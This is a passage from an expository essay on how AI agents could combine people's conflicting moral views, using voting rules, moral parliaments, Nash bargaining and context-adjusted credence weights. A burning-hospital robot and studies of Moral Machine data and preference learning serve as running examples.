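The combined ranking also cannot treat the two acts as tied. If the robot brought out some bandages along with the insulin, everyone would rank that rescue above the plain one, but Farah would still rank it below saving the patient. If the plain rescue tied with saving the patient, the rescue with bandages would have to rank above saving the patient, and Dina and Emil would again override Farah. The combined ranking must therefore leave the two acts unranked. Adler's full proof, which builds on work by the economist John Weymark, extends this result to any number of people.

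Requiring unanimity can leave acts unranked, which is a serious problem for an agent that has to act. Suppose Farah changes her mind and now ranks the patient first, the insulin second and withdrawing last. All three residents prefer saving the patient to withdrawing, but they disagree about the other two pairs. If the designers tell the robot to withdraw unless everyone prefers something else, it saves the patient. If they tell it to save the insulin unless everyone prefers something else, it saves the insulin, although two of the three would rather it saved the patient. The residents' views are the same in both cases, so the designers' choice of default decides the outcome. In a country of a million people, one dissenter is enough to leave two acts unranked, so the default would settle almost everything that people argue about.

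### Which axiom to give up

Adler was studying ideal-advisor theories, in which a gap in the ranking of two acts just means that neither is morally better. Designers of AI agents can't leave such gaps, so they have reason to give up an axiom.

Designers could drop Universal Domain, since people's disagreements are sometimes orderly. If residents disagree only about how cautious the robot should be, and each likes a level of caution less the further it is from their favourite, majority votes among an odd number of residents never produce a cycle. Adler rules this option out by also requiring that the same pattern of rankings always produce the same combined ranking, whatever the acts are. If there are some situations in which any pattern can occur, the Unanimity Rule must then apply in every situation. This requirement makes sense if people's preferences alone constitute moral facts. Designers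 need not accept it, and could use majority votes where disagreement is orderly and another rule elsewhere.

Adler also considers using more than rankings, but doubts that the extra numbers would measure anything. It would be odd to say that new rules for factory farms leave a believer in animal rights more morally satisfied than a sceptic. That is a fair objection to comparisons between people, but people do say that murder is much worse than lying, and a ranking leaves out how much worse they think it is.

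That leaves Independence, which Adler finds intuitive because whether a policy that promotes happiness is better than one that promotes liberty shouldn't depend on whether the government is also considering a health policy. Still, Adler accepts that someone might reject Independence after seeing how much the Unanimity Rule leaves unranked.

### Borda voting

The best-known rule that violates Independence is the Borda count. If there are no ties, each voter gives an act one point for every act they rank below it. When moral theories only rank acts, MacAskill and colleagues recommend weighting each theory's points by one's credence in that theory. In their example, a judge is very confident that a defendant is innocent, but a crowd will riot and kill several people if she acquits him now.

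| Theory | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 35% | Convict, retrial, acquit |
| Common-sense morality | 34% | Retrial, acquit, convict |
| Deontology | 31% | Acquit, retrial, convict |

The Borda count gives convicting 35 × 2 = 70 points, a retrial 35 + 34 × 2 + 31 = 134, and acquitting 34 + 31 × 2 = 96. It therefore chooses the retrial, which every theory ranks first or second. Following the theory with the most credence would instead mean convicting a man who is probably innocent.

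The retrial would also win a majority vote against either alternative. Many voting theorists think that any option like this should always win, but MacAskill and colleagues object that methods with this guarantee can punish a view for gaining support. Their example works equally well as a survey of 16 residents:

| Residents | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | *A*, *B*, *C*, *D* |
| 3 | *D*, *A*, *B*, *C* |
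| 3 | *D*, *A*, *C*, *B* |
| 4 | *B*, *C*, *D*, *A* |
| 1 | *C*, *D*, *B*, *A* |

One such method picks the option whose worst defeat is narrowest. Here it picks *D*, which loses to *C* by 10 to 6, because each of the others has a heavier defeat. If four more people with the last resident's ranking answer the survey, *D* loses to *C* by 14 to 6, and *B* wins because its worst defeat is 11 to 9. The newcomers prefer *D* to *B*, so they would have done better by not answering. Under the Borda count, their answers change the winner from *A* to *D*, which they prefer.

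The Borda count has its own weakness, which is that the result depends on how designers list the options. Suppose 60% of residents want the robot to save the insulin and 40% want it to save the patient. With two options, the insulin wins. But the robot could carry the patient out through the door or the window, and everyone thinks the door is slightly better:

| Option | Points from the 60% | Points from the 40% | Total |
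|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Patient, by the door | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Patient, by the window | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Rescuing the patient now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about which rescue is right. If there were 100 ways of carrying the patient out and everyone ranked them in the same order, 1% of residents could defeat the other 99%. MacAskill and colleagues' remedy would help here too, since it gives each option a size and divides that size when the option splits.

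People can exploit the same weakness. If 60% rank three acts *A*, *B*, *C* and 40% rank them *B*, *A*, *C*, then *A* wins by 160 points to 140. If the 40% falsely rank *A* last, *A* drops to 120 and *B* wins.

### Voting systems in practice

Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues published a voting system for self-driving cars in 2018, using data from about 1.3 million people who had answered the Moral Machine's dilemmas. They fitted a weighted-sum model to each person's answers, averaged the weights, and had the car choose the option that scored highest under the averaged model. They proved that this option would also win a Borda vote among people whose rankings varied randomly around that model. The car can therefore decide quickly, without tallying a vote for each accident. But the method treats moral disagreement as random variation around a single view.

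The *WeBuildAI* project, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described in 2019, kept people's models separate. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes on donated food, built models of how they thought it should allocate donations. They could compare pairs of recipients, write down rules, and choose whichever model represented them better. For each donation, the models ranked the possible recipients, and a weighted Borda vote combined the rankings into recommendations for a human dispatcher. This method is much closer to learning ethical preferences than fitting a model to a few anonymous answers, because participants could check what the system had learned about them.

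Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, tested Borda voting on the answers of 51,122 people who had answered all 13 of their Moral Machine dilemmas. They counted how often each person's choices fitted each of six principles, such as saving the most human lives, saving the most years of life, and sparing pedestrians who were crossing legally. They then divided 100 imaginary delegates among the principles in proportion to these counts. Each delegate scored an option 1, 0 or −1, using 0 when its principle gave no clear answer.

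The researchers compared this system with a majority vote and with following the largest group of delegates, and counted how many of the six principles each decision respected or violated. Borda voting seemed to do well on average, but they declined to call it significantly better because they thought that would be misleading when the results depended so much on how they had defined the principles. For example, they had left out virtue ethics because it was too hard to formalise. The test could not have shown much about Borda voting anyway, because with only two options the method is a majority vote in which delegates can abstain.

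Developers may already use a Borda count without intending to. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that fitting one reward model to many people's pooled comparisons implicitly ranks options by Borda count. The reason is easiest to see when people compare every pair equally often, because an option's fitted score and its Borda score then both depend on how often it wins across all its comparisons. In the example with the door and the window, the insulin wins 60% of its comparisons. The door wins 40% against the insulin and 100% against the window, an average of 70%. A robot trained on the pooled answers would carry the patient out through the door, although most residents want it to save the insulin.

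Later work has found further problems with this kind of training. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proved that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, standard methods can rank one option above another even when everyone prefers the second. In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang measured how far the trained system can fall short of the highest average utility. They proved a better worst-case guarantee for an alternative method that looks for a policy no other policy would beat in a majority vote.

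### The moral parliament

Voting on one decision at a time gives people no chance to trade. In a blog post, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it, though he offered this as a metaphor rather than a finished method. Newberry and Ord developed the idea further in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021).

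In their version, delegates negotiate and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. Even a small group's votes then matter, so a majority has a reason to offer it a compromise. The option with the most votes actually wins, which avoids the risk that a lottery picks something almost everyone rejects. This requires the delegates not to know how the vote really works, which is possible for imaginary delegates but harder to ensure for the residents of a country, who could read the rules.

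Newberry and Ord illustrate the parliament with Kira, who is choosing her dinner:

| View | Credence | Permissible dinners |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40% | Pork pie |
| Vertebrates matter, but clams don't | 30% | Linguine with clams |
| All animals matter | 10% | Lentil curry |
| Eating pork is forbidden | 20% | Linguine, curry |

The view with the most credence recommends the pie, and the linguine is most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry, because 60 of its 100 delegates strongly oppose the pie, ten strongly oppose the linguine, and nobody strongly opposes the curry. But they are guessing how the negotiation would go. The linguine is permissible to 50 delegates and the curry to only 30, so the delegates might agree on the linguine instead. Until someone specifies the negotiation more fully, a designer can't program it.

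### Bargaining and the Nash product

Bargaining theory gives negotiations a definite result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It requires scores, but not a common scale. Each theory *t* has a *disagreement point* *d*ₜ, the score it would get if the negotiations failed. The agent multiplies the theories' gains over these points, after raising each gain to the power of the theory's credence, and picks the act with the largest product. Equivalently, it picks the act with the largest value of

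Σ *c*(*t*) × ln(*t*(*a*) − *d*ₜ)

Suppose two groups of equal size have disagreement points of 0. One act gives them scores of 10 and 1, and another gives them 5 and 5. The first act has the larger sum, 11 to 10, but the second has the larger product, 25 to 10. If the first group multiplies all its scores by 1,000, the first act's lead in the sum grows to 10,001 against 5,005. The second act still has the larger product, 25,000 to 10,000, because multiplying all of one group's scores by the same number multiplies every act's product by that number.

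When people bargain, the disagreement point is whatever would happen without a deal. There is no such fact for moral theories, so someone has to choose it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss using:

- the lowest score each theory gives to any available act, or to any act worth considering;
- the average result of picking a theory at random, with probabilities equal to the credences, and following it;
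- a fixed alternative, such as doing nothing.

The choice of disagreement point can decide the outcome. Suppose two equally large groups score policy X at 10 and 4, and policy Y at 6 and 6. If having no robot is worth 0 to both groups, multiplying their gains gives 40 for X and 36 for Y, so X wins. If having no robot is worth 3 to the second group, the gains are 10 and 1 under X and 6 and 3 under Y, so Y wins by 18 to 10. The second group does better because it has less to lose from a failed deal. A group could therefore gain by pretending not to mind about failed negotiations, and whoever sets the disagreement point has much the same power as whoever sets the default under the Unanimity Rule.

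Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also let the agent choose a lottery over acts. In the smoke-filled hallway, where utilitarianism has 99% of the credence and deontology has 1%, each theory's best act is the other's worst. If the disagreement points are the theories' lowest scores, both rooms have a product of zero. The solution is then a lottery that sends the robot left with probability 0.99.

Without lotteries, bargaining can let a tiny group block an act that everyone else strongly prefers. Suppose 99% of residents score an act at 10 and an alternative at 1, while the other 1% score the act at 0 and the alternative at 1. With disagreement points of 0, the product of residents' gains from the first act is zero, so the alternative wins. With lotteries, the robot would choose the first act about 98.9% of the time.

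Lotteries also weaken the case that bargaining finds good compromises. Newberry and Ord argue that maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) tends to favour acts that one theory rates very highly and another rates as barely acceptable, such as the one with scores of 10 and 1. But if there is also an act with scores of 1 and 10, tossing a coin between the two gives each side 5.5 on average. The product of these averages is 30.25, compared with 25 for scores of 5 and 5, so bargaining would favour the coin toss.

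Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a similar problem about a donor torn between fighting poverty and helping animals. Many people would split the money, and Kaczmarek and colleagues note that some real philanthropists split their donations roughly in proportion to their credences. The bargaining solution allows a split, but if each theory's scores rise in proportion to the money, it ranks the split no higher than a suitably weighted lottery that gives everything to one cause. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split their donations would be as happy with the lottery.

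The way designers group decisions matters too. In another of their examples, Jenny has equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend $1 million on reducing the risk of human extinction or on helping homeless people. The utilitarian score comes first in each cell:

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
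| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If the theories bargain over each decision separately, Jenny tosses a coin for each, and the expected score is 0 under both theories. If they bargain over both decisions together, each theory concedes the one that matters less by its own scoring. Jenny then lets the two die and spends the money on reducing extinction risk, and these choices together score 9 under both theories. Ideally, the theories would bargain once over everything an agent will ever do, but nobody could calculate the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of MEC.

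### Which compromise people prefer

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people prefer to maximize the sum or the product of different groups' benefits. They asked adults in the United States to imagine a health department choosing between three proposals, each affecting three equally large groups. A proposal might shorten each group's wait for an appointment or add years to people's lives. In the main set of scenarios, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101 units. A proposal with benefits of 101, 101 and 1 has a larger sum than one with 51, 51 and 51 (203 to 153), but a much smaller product (10,201 to 132,651).

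Participants chose the "best compromise". Some saw only the numbers, while others also saw charts. In one chart, the proposal with the largest sum covered the most area. In the other, the one with the largest product filled the most volume. There were 102 participants in each condition, and these were their choices in scenarios where the two rules disagreed:

| Charts shown | Chose the largest product | Chose the largest sum | Chose neither |
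|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 16% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 29% |

People's preference for the product can't be due to the charts, because the product did best with the chart designed to illustrate the sum. People also preferred the product to maximising the smallest benefit, and to a sum with a penalty for inequality.

The result is clear, but the study tested a narrower question than what an agent should do in a morally divided society. Participants divided material benefits between groups rather than choosing between moral views, and the word "compromise" may have encouraged them to look for an even split. All the groups were the same size, so the study doesn't show how much people would concede to 1% of a population. In existing data, the two rules also gave different answers in only 89 of 12,600 cases from the Moral Machine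 and 1,521 of 98,694 from a collection of everyday moral dilemmas.

### What an intense minority gets

In the hallway, MEC sends the robot to the right because the deontologists see 9,000 times as much at stake. Rules that don't add up scores treat the same 1% very differently:

| Rule | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Unanimity | Follows its default |
| Majority or Borda vote | Goes left |
| Moral parliament, for this decision alone | Probably goes left |
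| Bargaining with lotteries | Goes left with a probability of 0.99 |

None of these results would change if the deontologists multiplied their scores by a million. All four rules therefore prevent the most obvious form of fanaticism, in which a small group gets its way by inflating its scores, but small groups can still have outsized influence in other ways. Under the Unanimity Rule, two residents with opposite rankings can leave every pair of acts unranked, however strongly everyone else agrees. The Borda count isn't fanatical at any credence below 0.5 by Szabo and colleagues' definition, because with two acts it is a majority vote. But a small group can still win if the options include many versions of its favourite act.

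Because a vote ignores stakes, it lets the mild preference of 51% defeat a grave objection from 49%, as the median does. The Unanimity Rule protects the 49% only if the default suits them, and it gives a single mildly annoyed resident the same protection.

Bargaining over many decisions at once is more promising, because a minority can give way on decisions it cares little about in return for concessions on those it cares a lot about. Newberry and Ord make the same point about their delegates, who have a limited number of votes to trade, no matter how serious they think every issue is. In 1,000 fires like the one in the hallway, the deontologists would get their way every time under MEC and never under a majority vote. If a separate lottery decided each fire, they would get their way in about ten, chosen at random. If the fires differed and the two sides bargained over all of them together,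 the deontologists could use their influence in the fires that mattered most to them.

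## Changing the weights to fit the situation

Surveys about moral dilemmas usually tell people what each choice will lead to. A resident who answers like a utilitarian is supporting utilitarianism applied to known outcomes. But the robot in the burning hospital has to forecast quickly, on a small computer, how long the blockade will last, and its utilitarian score for saving the insulin is only as reliable as that forecast. So 60% support for utilitarianism in a survey may not justify giving 60% of the weight to the robot's rough attempt at utilitarian reasoning.

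Szabo and Modgil propose that the agent start with the survey's credences and adjust them as it scores each act. A theory can then carry more weight for one act than for another.

### Four reasons to adjust a weight

One reason to change the weights is limited computing time. In Szabo and Modgil's story, the robot quickly forecasts that the blockade will last, but a longer analysis would have shown that it will probably end soon. If the robot follows a rule to fight fires wherever someone is in immediate danger, it goes to the patient whichever forecast it makes. Utilitarian calculation is slow because the agent has to compare many possible plans, predict their effects and allow for how other people will react. An agent that can carry out any combination of 30 tasks has over a billion plans to compare. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) uses the ingredients of a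 salad to illustrate this.

But Stenseke also finds that most of the problems posed by deontology and virtue ethics are too hard to solve efficiently in general. For one logic of obligation, no algorithm can settle every case. Szabo and Modgil acknowledge the dispute and point out that a computer can check rules quickly if they are written in a simple enough logic. Designers should therefore measure how long each theory's calculations take on the actual robot, rather than assume that rules are always quick to check.

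Uncertainty is another reason to change the weights. An agent may be unsure of the facts, of whether an act will work, or of its wider consequences. Szabo and Modgil argue that doubt about wider consequences counts particularly against utilitarianism. The five people on a trolley track might be escaped murderers, and the one person on the other track might be a scientist about to make a major medical discovery. However, some residents may have chosen the patient in the survey because they distrust long-range forecasts, and lowering utilitarianism's weight again would then count the same doubt twice.

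Szabo and Modgil would give a theory based on rules less weight in situations its rules did not anticipate. For example, a rule against vehicles in the park protects pedestrians, but whoever wrote it probably wasn't thinking of an ambulance coming for an injured visitor.

The last reason concerns *supererogatory* acts, which are good but go beyond what morality requires. In the tunnel example, people may judge that the self-driving car must crash if the only alternative is to hit the pedestrians. If it can scrape along the wall instead, sacrificing the passenger may seem more than anyone can demand. Szabo and Modgil would then lower the weight of the utilitarian view that the car should crash. But many utilitarians deny that any act goes beyond duty, so designers who made this adjustment would be taking sides in a moral dispute, which they would not be doing if they adjusted for computing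 time, a matter of fact.

### The product and the minimum

To make the adjustments, designers give each theory *t* and act *a* one or more factors *g*(*a*, *t*), which are greater than 0 and at most 1. A low factor means that the theory's score for that act deserves less trust in the situation. Szabo and Modgil define two ways to combine the factors with the original credence *c*(*t*):

product: *c*ₐ(*t*) = α × *c*(*t*) × *g*₁(*a*, *t*) × … × *g*ₘ(*a*, *t*)

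minimum: *c*ₐ(*t*) = α × the smallest of *c*(*t*), *g*₁(*a*, *t*), …, *g*ₘ(*a*, *t*)

The number α makes the weights for each act add up to 1, so it can differ from act to act.

In the hospital, the starting credences are 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology. Utilitarianism gets a factor of 0.1 for the left room, where the insulin is, because of the poor forecast. All other factors are 1. Multiplying each credence by its factor gives 0.06 and 0.4 for the left room, which rescale to about 0.13 and 0.87. Taking the smaller of the two instead gives 0.1 and 0.4, which rescale to 0.2 and 0.8. The left room's total falls from 0.6 to about 0.13 with the product or 0.2 with the minimum. The right room keeps its original weights, so its total stays at 1.2. The robot would have gone right without the adjustment, which only increases the right room's lead.

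Szabo and Modgil call the minimum "risk-averse" because a high factor cannot make up for a low one. But this is also true of the product before rescaling, since no factor is above 1. At that stage, the product is never larger than the minimum, and it can be smaller. For example, two factors of 0.5 have a minimum of 0.5 but a product of 0.25.

The minimum can also favour small groups. Suppose one theory has a credence of 0.99, another has 0.01, and both get a factor of 0.1. Under the product, the equal discounts cancel, so the weights stay the same. The minimum cuts 0.99 to 0.1 but leaves 0.01 unchanged, so the second theory's weight rises from 1% to about 9%.

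### Overruling every theory

Szabo and Modgil then replace deontology in the example with *two-level utilitarianism*, under which an agent follows rules in familiar situations and calculates consequences in unfamiliar ones. Under ordinary *act utilitarianism*, which judges each act by its consequences, the left room scores 1 and the right room scores 0. The two-level theory includes a rule to save lives wherever possible, so the right room scores 3. It has no rule about insulin, so the agent calculates the consequences and forecasts a long blockade, which gives the left room a score of 4.

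Both theories now prefer the left room. But the robot's computer is so weak in this version that every score based on calculation gets a factor of 0.1. Only the two-level score for the right room comes from a rule, so only that score keeps a factor of 1. The table shows the results with the product:

| | Left: weight | Left: score | Right: weight | Right: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
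| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **2.2** | | **2.61** |

The robot enters the right room, although both theories say it should go left. This violates the weak Pareto principle.

The right room wins because its total rises from 1.2 to 2.61, while the left room's stays at 2.2. The bad forecast doesn't change the left room's total because both of its scores get the same discount, so the discounts cancel. The right room scores 0 under act utilitarianism, but the robot gives that score less weight because it can't calculate it reliably. If it could, the right room's total would be 1.2 and the robot would go left, so worse information about the right room raises its total.

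The result also depends on multiplying the factors. Taking the minimum of the same factors instead gives the left room weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and the right room weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The totals are then 2.5 for the left room and 2.4 for the right, so the robot goes left.

Szabo and Modgil prove that such reversals are possible whenever two conditions hold:

- *Context surjectivity*: suitable factors can turn any starting credences into any other set of weights, separately for each act.
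- *Inter-theoretic responsiveness*: if one theory's score for act *a* is higher than some theory's score for act *b*, some choice of weights ranks *a* above *b*.

Both functions satisfy the first condition, and maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) satisfies the second. A reversal can be constructed when all the theories prefer *b* but one theory's score for *a* is higher than another's score for *b*. In the example, the two-level theory gives the right room 3, while act utilitarianism gives the left room 1. If nearly all of the right room's weight is on the two-level theory and nearly all of the left room's weight is on act utilitarianism, the right room wins.

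The highest-median rule fails in the same way, because a theory with more than half of an act's weight determines that act's median. But if every score for the preferred act is higher than every score for the other act, no weights can produce a reversal under either rule.

### The comparison with Simpson's paradox

Szabo and Modgil defend the result as a version of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern that holds in every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. In graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for example, men were more likely than women to get in overall, but researchers found no bias towards men in any individual department. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

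Suppose an easy department admits 80% of women and 75% of men, while a hard one admits 30% of women and 25% of men. If 80 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women apply to the easy department, and the rest apply to the hard one, 65 men and 40 women get in. The two rooms correspond to the men and the women, and the theories to the departments. The theory with the higher scores has 87% of the weight in the right room but only 40% in the left room.

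Having the same arithmetic doesn't make the reversal acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) explains that whether to trust the combined or the separate figures depends on the question. The separate figures are the relevant ones for deciding whether Berkeley's departments discriminated. By analogy, the robot should follow the theories' separate verdicts, which both favour the left room.

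*Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) gives a more general test. If an act makes a result more likely in every group, it must also do so overall, provided that the act doesn't change the groups' relative sizes. A drug that helps both men and women therefore helps people in general, because taking it doesn't change anyone's sex. The combined figures can be the right ones for judging a treatment when it affects the factor that divides the groups, as when a drug changes patients' blood pressure. The robot's case is more like the first example, because entering the right room changes neither how many residents support each theory nor which theory is true.

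### Same weights, different zero points

Designers can avoid the reversal by using one set of adjusted weights for every act. If each theory scores the left room higher, multiplying both of its scores by the same weight keeps the left room ahead, so the left room also has the higher total. With the left room's weights, the totals are 2.2 for the left room and 1.2 for the right. With the right room's weights, they are about 3.61 and 2.61. The left room leads by one point in both cases, so the robot goes left. However, designers can no longer discount a theory's forecast about one room while trusting its judgement about the other.

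When the weights differ by act, the result also depends on where each theory's scale starts, as it does with the highest median. Suppose act utilitarianism scores the rooms 2 and 1 instead of 1 and 0. It still prefers the same room by one point, but the extra point adds 0.6 to the left room's total and only 0.13 to the right room's. The totals become 2.8 for the left room and 2.74 for the right, so the robot goes left instead of right.

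### Agreement based on a bad forecast

The best reply Szabo and Modgil could give is that agreement is worth little when it rests on poor information. Both theories prefer the left room because of the same forecast about the blockade, so their agreement doesn't make the forecast any more likely to be right. By contrast, the robot knows that the patient will die without help.

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) describes a case where an observer should reject even a unanimous judgement. Two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones, and put it back. Each sees only their own ball. Someone who draws a white ball will think the other person probably drew a black one, which would make the total number of white balls drawn odd. If both people say "odd", an observer can work out that both drew white, so the total is two and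 both people are wrong.

The observer is right to overrule them because the observer can infer from their combined answers something that neither of them knows. The hospital robot has no such extra knowledge, only a reason to distrust its forecast. In another of Mongin's examples, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour, some because they hope it will end the old way of life and others because they expect it to preserve it. Mongin argues that this agreement gives an outside organisation no reason either to build the bridge or to oppose it. Likewise, a bad forecast is a reason to disregard the two theories' agreement, but not to do the opposite of what they recommend.

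The robot can instead treat the forecast as uncertainty about the facts and account for it within each theory. Suppose 30 diabetics will die without the insulin if the blockade lasts, and none will if it ends. If the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that the blockade will last, saving the insulin saves three people on average, still more than the one patient. At 2%, it saves only 0.6, so act utilitarianism favours saving the patient. The two-level theory's score for the insulin would fall too. If the right room then scored higher under both theories, the robot could go there without overruling either.

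This lowers the left room's score directly, which the adjusted weights did not do. The robot may not have time to estimate the probability well, but its designers could test beforehand how often its quick forecasts are right. They should also make it cautious about unusually high estimates, because an agent that picks the highest of several rough estimates will tend to pick one that is too high.

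New situations may not require new weights either. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an agent always aim to act in ways the people affected would agree to under fair conditions, but change how it reasons. The agent follows a rule in ordinary cases and simulates a negotiation when a case is unusual or the stakes are high. It could conclude that park visitors would agree to let the ambulance in, without giving less weight to anyone's moral theory.

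Levine and colleagues tested four language models on 120 easy and 120 hard cases, such as whether to open an unreachable colleague's protected file. Models told to follow rules did well on the easy cases and poorly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate bargaining were nearly always right but produced the most text, while models told to choose a method fell in between. The test favoured bargaining because the researchers wrote the correct answers and based them on what a bargain would recommend. A divided society may reject agreement as its moral aim, but designers could still give each moral theory its own quick and slow methods.

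### Fanaticism and control over the factors

Szabo and Modgil leave open whether adjustments would reduce fanaticism. Adjustments could reduce or increase it. In the smoke-filled hallway, 1% support for deontology sends the robot right, and about 0.011% would be enough. If deontology gets a factor of 0.01 for both rooms because the situation is novel, its weight falls to about 0.010% and the robot goes left. If utilitarianism gets a factor of 0.1 instead, deontology's weight rises to about 9%. A fixed factor also can't stop a group from claiming still higher stakes, because higher scores can offset a low factor just as they offset a low credence in the proof by Szabo and colleagues.

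Szabo and Modgil don't say who should choose the factors, and they don't claim that people do or should adjust their credences in either of these ways. But whoever chooses the factors can control the result. For example, a designer using the product can turn credences of 0.6 and 0.4 into weights of 0.1 and 0.9 with factors of about 0.074 and 1. A developer could survey a whole country and then override the results with a few settings that look technical.

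The robot's operators should therefore not be allowed to set the factors during a fire. Engineers could use published tests to set the factors for computing time and forecasting, and independent auditors could check the results. Residents should decide whether an act can be beyond duty, since that is a moral question. Everyone should know the factors before they know which room those factors will favour in a particular fire.

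To make abuse easier to detect, the robot could record both what it did and what it would have done with the original credences. Auditors could then look for decisions that the factors reversed, especially decisions that went against every theory. If the factors helped deontology in 300 of 1,000 simulated fires and utilitarianism in only five, the cause could be abuse or poor long-range forecasts. The auditors could check the forecasts against what happened in the simulations. If the forecasts had usually been right, the developer would have to explain the low factors.
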